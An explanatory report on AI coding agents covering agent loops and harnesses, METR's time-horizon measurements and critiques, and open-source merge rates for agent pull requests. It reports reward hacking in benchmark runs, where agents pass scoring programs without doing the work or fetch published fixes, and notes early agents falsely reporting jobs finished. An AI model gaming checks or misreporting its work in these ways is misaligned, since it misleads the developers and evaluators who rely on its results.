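# Which programming tasks AI coding agents handle well, where they fail, and why this changes with each model

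## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean for it to handle a task?

A coding agent is a program that carries out software work from an instruction in ordinary language. It combines a large language model, which generates text and code, with software that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and respond to the results. A developer might type "fix the failing tests" and come back to find that the agent has changed the faulty file and the tests pass. Agents now take on jobs ranging from one-line repairs to projects that run for days, with uneven success.

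Before coding agents, tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next bit of code as the programmer typed. Chatbots followed, and developers copied code between them and their editors. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the developer Michael Lynch (2026) recalls doing this until February 2025, when he first used an agent that edited the files directly. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a workspace that gives agents direct access to the editor, the command line and the browser (Fortune, 2025). A year later the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each of which takes a piece of the job. The page also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode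 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) from the company Cognition, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%.

### One bug, from report to pull request

Suppose a user of a free calendar program finds that it crashes on 29 February and reports this on the project's website. Programmers call such a report an issue. A developer opens an agent in the folder that holds the project's code and tells it to fix the issue.

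*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's agent Codex runs to handle a request. The software around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the folder and the agent's permissions, and finally the developer's request. The model replies with either a message for the developer or, more often early on, a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The software then runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when a reply contains no tool request.

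For the calendar bug, the rounds would resemble the steps in *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent. The agent runs the project's tests, reads the error message, searches for the files that deal with dates, reads them, edits the faulty lines and runs the tests again. A test is a small program that calls the code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here, a test might check that the day after 28 February 2028 is 29 February. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark study, testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task for each of the three models compared.

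The agent or the developer then submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Maintainers are responsible for what enters the code, and they rely on tests for part of the review. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how tests are used in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and its change must make certain failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. Maintainers also look for problems that tests seldom catch, such as code that other developers will struggle to read.

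A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (short fragments of text that are also the unit of price). The prompt grows with every round of the loop, so on longer jobs the software eventually replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Longer jobs can also end too early, because the loop stops when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the bug is gone. Lynch complains that early agents often reported a job as finished when they had hardly started it.

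### The model and the harness

Developers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the parts as the control loop, the tool interface and context management. Lynch compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body. People often use one name for both the model and the harness, which causes confusion because the two change on different schedules. Popular harnesses get more than two releases a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), and nobody trains new models that often.

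When an agent improves, the model usually accounts for most of the gain. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness (the software around the model), scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. The harness also affects the score. In the same survey, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness.

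Most comparisons of that sort rely on a single run, which is a weakness because results can vary even when nothing changes. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated identical runs to measure that variation. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because in early trials with web access, 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix. On 45 hard tasks, which annotators estimated would each take a person at least an hour, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points in most comparisons between harnesses. The choice of model made far more difference. In Claude Code, a self-hosted Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37.

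There are exceptions, and some are large. With one model in the same study, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. The harness also matters more when context is tightly limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

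The harness has its largest effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, even though their success rates were no more than 8 points apart. Further engineering of a harness does not reliably improve it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares 35 releases of one harness on the same model. According to Liu and Han's summary, scores did not improve significantly and token use nearly doubled.

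Both the model and the harness can matter less than the task. Across 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The study covered only three models, and a pool as varied as Liu and Han's would surely have raised the model's share. Even so, anyone who wants to predict whether an agent will succeed should look closely at the task.

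### The task boundary

The task boundary separates the tasks that an agent completes often enough for someone to hand them over from those it does not. For any given model, the boundary depends on what counts as success, how often the agent must succeed, how much help a person gives it and how much money that person will spend.

The edge of AI's abilities is commonly called a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), which reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Consultants with GPT-4 did better on 18 tasks but worse on a business problem that the researchers had chosen as beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that problem, 84% of consultants without AI answered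 correctly, compared with 60% to 71% of those with it.

Whether an agent handles a task can depend on the standard of success alone. One task from stdlib, a large library of JavaScript code, was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. This is fiddly because a family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several. The evaluation group METR, in its *Research Update* (2025), gave this task and 17 other real issues to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The function's human author had written 26 test cases, which the agent could not see. They included Hindi words, empty texts and emoji with various skin tones.

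Suppose an agent's version passes all 26 tests. If success means passing the tests, the task lies inside the boundary. If success means that a maintainer would merge the change as it stands, the task may well lie outside. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand. Four had passed the tests for their task, but METR judged none of those four ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or typing faults. The task could still be inside the boundary if success means saving the developer time. METR roughly estimated, from very few cases, that repairing a change that had passed its tests would take 26 minutes on average. The 18 issues had taken people 1.3 hours each, so the developer saves time unless reading the agent's code takes up the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, so the example illustrates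 the definition but doesn't show what agents can do now.

A single success doesn't show that an agent can handle a task, because a model's replies vary from run to run and the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. How high the success rate needs to be depends on how easily someone can spot a failure and how much harm a missed one would do. One success in two may be enough for a button on a web page, where a failure is obvious, but not for a change to a billing system. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has only about a 35% chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure (0.9^10). Any claim about which tasks an agent can handle should therefore include a success rate. The time horizon, for example, measures the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed 50% or 80% of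 the time.

Whether an agent handles a task can also depend on whether someone is there to help it. A developer using Claude Code can stop the agent mid-job, type a correction while it works, or ask for a plan before it edits anything. Lynch once started a long job at bedtime and found in the morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a git branch (a separate line of work on the same code). The job failed as unattended work, though a one-word reply might have saved it.

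Researchers face the same choice when they design a test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half. But the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

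Users can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), Simon Willison had GPT-6.2 Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle, which cost about 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at "max". A cheaper model may do nearly as well. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

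Failed runs cost money too, and often more than successful ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. If a success costs $1 and a failure $1.80, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.45 per finished task, and one that succeeds half the time costs $2.80, not counting the time people spend finding out which runs failed. A price cut can make more tasks worth giving to an agent even if its performance doesn't improve. For example, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, so some tasks that weren't worth giving to the older model are worth giving to the newer one.

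## How long a programming task can an agent finish, and how fast is that growing?

The best coding agents of late 2026 can finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person a working week, and the length of task they can finish has recently doubled about every three and a half months. Both figures come from METR, whose time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure this length. The evidence is stronger for the growth rate than for the length, and both figures describe mostly tidy, self-contained tasks that a program can score.

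### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) proposed expressing an agent's ability as the time a person would need to do the same work. The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a person from about a second to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a scoring program that passes or fails the result.

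METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one engineer needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long, rather than the 5 hours an ordinary average would give. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human timing and relies on an expert's estimate.

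Next, METR puts a model in a harness and runs it on every task, typically six to eight times, with a limit on tokens and time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so a model with a 10-hour horizon may never have worked for 10 hours.

METR then plots the agent's success rate on each task against the task's human time. The time axis is logarithmic, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as wide as the step from 10 hours to 20. Through these points METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

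p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives exactly one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that best match the observed passes and failures. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

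horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket equals 1/4.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Then (1/4)^(1/β) equals 1/5, so β is about 0.86. For a 4-hour task, (4/10)^0.86 is about 0.45, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.45, or about 69%. The table shows the predicted rates for other task lengths, both for this agent and for one with a 50% horizon of 20 hours and the same β.

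| Human time for the task | Success with a 10-hour horizon | Success with a 20-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 69% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 36% |
| 100 hours | 12% | 20% |

Measured this way, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 80% at 2 hours to 20% at 50 hours. If the 50% horizon doubles, those rates apply to tasks of 4 and 100 hours instead, so one doubling only modestly changes the odds on any one task. For a 40-hour task to reach 80% success, the 50% horizon would have to grow 20-fold, from 10 hours to 200. Those 4.3 doublings would take about 16 months at one every 3.6 months, or about 30 months at one every seven.

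The percentages are averages over many tasks of the same length, and an agent's chance of finishing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

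The same pattern holds across models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This limits how much a team can gain by retrying. If each attempt at a task near the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks. If GPT-5 instead always succeeds on a third of those tasks, always fails on another third, and has even odds on the rest, three attempts would produce a success on about 63%, and more attempts could not raise that above 67%. A team would do better to find out which third a task belongs to, but it can't tell from the task's length.

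### From 50 minutes to a working week

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and that this growth might have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

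By the end of 2025, the best models failed too few of the original 170 tasks for METR to measure their horizons well. The January 2026 suite has 31 tasks estimated to take a person at least 8 hours, up from 14, and METR used it to remeasure 14 models. The first five rows below show some of the results. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and follows a March correction to METR's curve fitting, which had overstated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

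| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
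| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals show how much the estimate might change if METR drew a different sample of tasks and runs. For the older models, they run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than five times the estimate, because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail.

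The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR used the new suite for models since 2023 and the old one for earlier models. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about sevenfold), and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold).

Part of that apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The old suite had given doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new tasks, the measured time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper. The models were the same, so these differences show how much a measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

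Even so, progress in early 2026 was faster than informed forecasters had expected. In January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would pass about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. By March Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

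METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite. It also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models still fell short of people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

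If the first figure describes the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline number, it puts GPT-6 Astra near 40 hours, about the level that Cotra had given a one-in-five chance. That figure is round, and the interval for Opus 4.6, whose ends differ by a factor of 12, suggests that horizons of that length are hard to measure precisely. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. It is close to the 109 days measured on the original suite for models since 2024 and slower than the 89 days measured on the January suite, so by itself it doesn't suggest that growth sped up further during 2026.

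### Few long tasks, and some false successes

METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take 8 hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR compared estimates with timings on tasks that had both and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take 4. The tasks with the longest listed times are also the most likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. METR's rough correction for this would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut.

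METR has so few long tasks that a handful of results can change a model's horizon by hours. It has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private, partly to keep them out of training data. When METR excluded the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR judged the successes legitimate.

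An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, for example by finding a stored answer or writing code that handles only the cases the program checks. Researchers call this reward hacking. Liu and Han saw something similar when agents with web access fetched the published fix for a bug. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also tries to close the loopholes, and it removed or rewrote tasks for the January suite partly because they were easy to reward hack.

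The horizon falls when reviewers reclassify a success as a failure and rises when they miss a hack. This hardly matters on short tasks, where many other results help determine the curve. On the longest tasks, a few of these decisions could shift the horizon by as much as those five research tasks did. A horizon of 12 or 40 hours therefore depends partly on how carefully people read the agent's work.

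A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which put the 50% point at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

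For a team deciding what to delegate, the 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon, but it also changes more with the choice of curve. METR estimates it at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) considers METR's 80% horizons wrong by an order of magnitude.

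Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Whose hours are they?

METR's participants see each task for the first time. METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor and warns that someone who knows the project would usually be faster. If a maintainer can fix a bug in an hour but a newcomer needs five, it is a 5-hour task on METR's scale. The agent in the worked example would succeed at it 65% of the time, compared with 88% for a 1-hour task. Maintainers who judge a task by how long it would take them will therefore tend to expect too much of the agent.

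Another of METR's choices, averaging only people's successful attempts, makes tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after 12 hours, that attempt isn't counted, although the task may well need more than 12 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

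Because people also fail at some of these tasks, the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that agents should be compared with people's success rates on the same tasks. It considers a fixed standard, such as 50%, misleading as tasks get longer. The post estimates that agents would match people's success rates in about 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to its participants' success rates because they had poor incentives to finish long tasks. That objection is reasonable, since a contractor who drops a 20-hour exercise tells us little about whether an employee would finish work they had to deliver.

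Task length also predicts success less well outside METR's suite. Kwa points to SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on it, although price should reflect the hours involved. Kwa had no explanation for this. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning fails. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal records from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's trend implies.

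### Does the growth rate survive the criticism?

Most of these errors affect the length of the horizons but not their growth rate. If METR's human times were all double the correct values, correcting them would halve every horizon from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 and leave the doubling time unchanged.

ErnestScribbler's check, published on 29 November 2026, supports this. METR treats each task's human time as exact, so ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times throughout the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

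An error distorts the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that can't be confirmed or ruled out from METR's public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low. Kwa argues that such errors matter little over the long run because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. The recent, faster rate is more vulnerable to them because it depends on long tasks that very few people have timed. Kwa also passes on a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

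Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon means the same amount of progress. They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the pattern of successes and failures. They found that difficulty for AI models rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes a human, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's.

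They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, then rescaled the result, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart seems to track general ability on these tasks well, even where the exact number of minutes is doubtful.

The evidence supports rapid exponential growth in the length of tasks of this kind that agents can finish. That length has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and probably every three to five months since 2023. The evidence also supports large differences between models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, whose confidence intervals are far apart. It isn't precise enough to rank two models whose time horizons differ by 10% or 20%.

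Extending the trend into the future is much riskier. Moss fitted four growth models to METR's data, and they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR had preferred an exponential because it fitted the 2019–2025 data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth showed no sign of slowing yet. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data could not have shown whether a slowdown was coming.

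Small differences in the assumed growth rate also add up quickly. The original seven-month trend put a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. From 40 hours, that is only about two more doublings, which would take a little over seven months at the recent rate. It is uncertain whether reaching 167 hours would mean the same kind of progress as earlier doublings. No task in METR's January 2026 suite takes longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that beyond that point difficulty will keep rising in the same way with the time a human needs. Longer projects also tend to involve other people, and no task in the suite required the agent to work with anyone.

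## Which kinds of change do open-source projects accept from agents?

Open-source projects merge agents' documentation changes most often and their attempts to make code faster least often. In the largest studies, projects merged 82% to 84% of documentation changes and about 55% of performance changes. These figures reflect everyday work better than METR's do, because somebody wanted most of the changes, and people rather than a scoring program decided whether to accept them. But all the data come from 2025 or the last days of 2024, and a merge rate (the share of pull requests merged) depends on much besides the agent's ability.

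### Merge rates by task type

Most of the studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of more than 930,000 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Researchers usually work with a subset from projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Russo's *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests in this subset, created between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025 across 2,807 repositories (a repository contains a project's code and its history). Five agents opened them: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A language model sorted the pull requests by type of task.

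*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only 7,156 of these pull requests, each with a final decision, a permissive licence, and at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers all 33,596 and appears to count those still open as unmerged. The table compares the two papers' merge rates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Ehsani and colleagues' rates for each agent.

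| Task type | Closed and reviewed pull requests | All pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chores, such as raising a version number | 84.0% | about 69% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 84% |
| Code style | 78.1% | about 78% |
| Continuous integration (automatic checks on each change) | 75.0% | 79% |
| Build settings | 72.5% | 74% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 71.2% | about 70% |
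| New features | 66.1% | about 71% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 64% |
| Tests | 61.5% | about 79% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 55% |

Documentation is near the top of both columns and performance is at the bottom. The same gap appears within each of the five agents, so it isn't just the result of one agent with a high merge rate writing most of the documentation.

The rankings of chores and tests change a great deal when unreviewed pull requests are included. Tests rank second from last among reviewed pull requests but near the top among all of them, mainly because of Codex, which opened 2,029 of the 2,356 test pull requests. Projects merged 84% of Codex's test changes overall, but only 59.6% of those in Pinna and colleagues' reviewed sample. How good agents seem to be at writing tests therefore depends on whether you count merges that nobody else reviewed.

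*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses narrower categories and newer data. It covers 9,428 closed pull requests by the same five agents in 489 Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025. A language model summarised each pull request, and a statistical method grouped the summaries by topic, which led to 24 categories. The researchers checked 100 pull requests by hand and found that 87 had a suitable label.

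In most periods, projects merged more than 80% of the agents' changes to automatic checks, documentation, typing errors and dependencies (outside code that a project relies on). Merge rates for changes to user interfaces, logging and cloud services were mostly between 60% and 80%. Rates were lowest or least stable for connecting software to language models, evaluating machine-learning models and editing JSON templates, which set the format of data that programs exchange.

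Mazloomzadeh and colleagues think that projects accept narrow changes with a clear meaning more readily than changes that require knowledge of the whole system. Editing a template, for example, may take only a few lines but can break every program that expects the old format. They didn't test this explanation, though some of their examples fit it. In the Kiln project, the maintainers merged a small Codex change to the test configuration within about a day. A later Codex pull request stayed open for about five weeks. The developer wrote that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and later closed it unfinished.

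### Merge rates by agent

An agent's merge rate depends on which pull requests the researchers count. In the next table, the first column comes from Ehsani and colleagues. The second comes from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which excludes pull requests that were still open. The third comes from Pinna and colleagues, and the last is Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' estimate for Python projects, adjusted for differences in merge rate between repositories.

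| Agent | All | Closed | Closed and reviewed | Python, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% | 59.6% |

Copilot's figure is 25 percentage points higher in the third column than in the first, although both columns cover the same 33,596 pull requests. Claude Code moves from third place to first in the Python data, which includes only 219 of its pull requests.

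Some of the differences come from how each product works. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Merged, Not Measured* that pull requests from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code come from the developer's own account, and that the developer usually merges them too. Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. A developer can also discard a bad Codex attempt before opening a pull request, whereas some of Copilot's failures happen in public. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes rejected bug fixes that contained no code and three that stopped because of a limit on requests to the agent.

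Comparing agents on the same type of task keeps differences in their mix of tasks from skewing the results. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents this way 64 times, and only six differences were statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Five of the six were for bug fixes, where projects merged 83.0% of Codex's pull requests, 80.4% of Cursor's and 45.6% of Devin's. Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation, 92.3%, but it had only 13 such pull requests, of which projects merged 12.

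### Why projects reject agents' work

Bad code accounts for only some of the rejections. Ehsani and colleagues randomly sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available, and looked for the main reason for each rejection. In 228 cases, no person had responded meaningfully before the pull request closed.

That leaves 334 pull requests that somebody had looked at. In 133 of them (40%) the code was at fault: 99 failed the automatic build or tests, 19 were wrong and 15 were incomplete. Another 188 (56%) didn't fit the project's needs or procedures. Of these, 142 duplicated other work and 24 added features that the maintainers didn't want. In the last 13, the agent had failed to follow a reviewer's instructions or there was a licensing problem.

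A duplicate pull request can contain good code. One maintainer closed a pull request because a later one combined several related changes, so the closure is not evidence of whether the first one worked. Either the agent or the developer who gave it the task could avoid some duplicates by checking for existing work before starting.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied larger projects, with at least 500 stars, and excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Of 353 rejections, they attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to other causes such as duplication, inactivity or a pull request opened as a test. They found no visible reason for the remaining 33.1%. Agents' mistakes could therefore explain between 36% and 69% of these rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections they caused.

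Maintainers also often reject people's pull requests without explanation. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and another 109 from humans. They found no explanation for the rejection of 69.0% of the agents' pull requests and 62.4% of the humans'. Bugs or broken compatibility accounted for about 1% of rejections in both groups. Inactivity accounted for 7.5% of rejections among agents and 2.8% among humans, but most of the agent cases came from Devin, which automatically closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. All eight pull requests that projects rejected for being too large came from agents, seven of them from Claude Code.

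Ehsani and colleagues found that agents' unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files than their merged ones. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

### Agents and people in the same projects

In Nakashima and colleagues' data, projects merged 82.6% of human pull requests, compared with 85.8% of Codex's and a smaller share of every other agent's. That comparison mixes different projects, authors and tasks. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, matching 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without it. The Claude Code pull requests came from 157 projects and were made between 24 February and 30 April 2025. The others go back as far as April 2024 because the researchers needed enough to match.

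Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Because the authors are the same people, their skill and reputation can't easily explain the gap of 7 points. The kind of work still might. Watanabe and colleagues classified samples of the merged pull requests by purpose, and allowed more than one label for each:

| Purpose | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
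| Bug fixes | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| New features | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |

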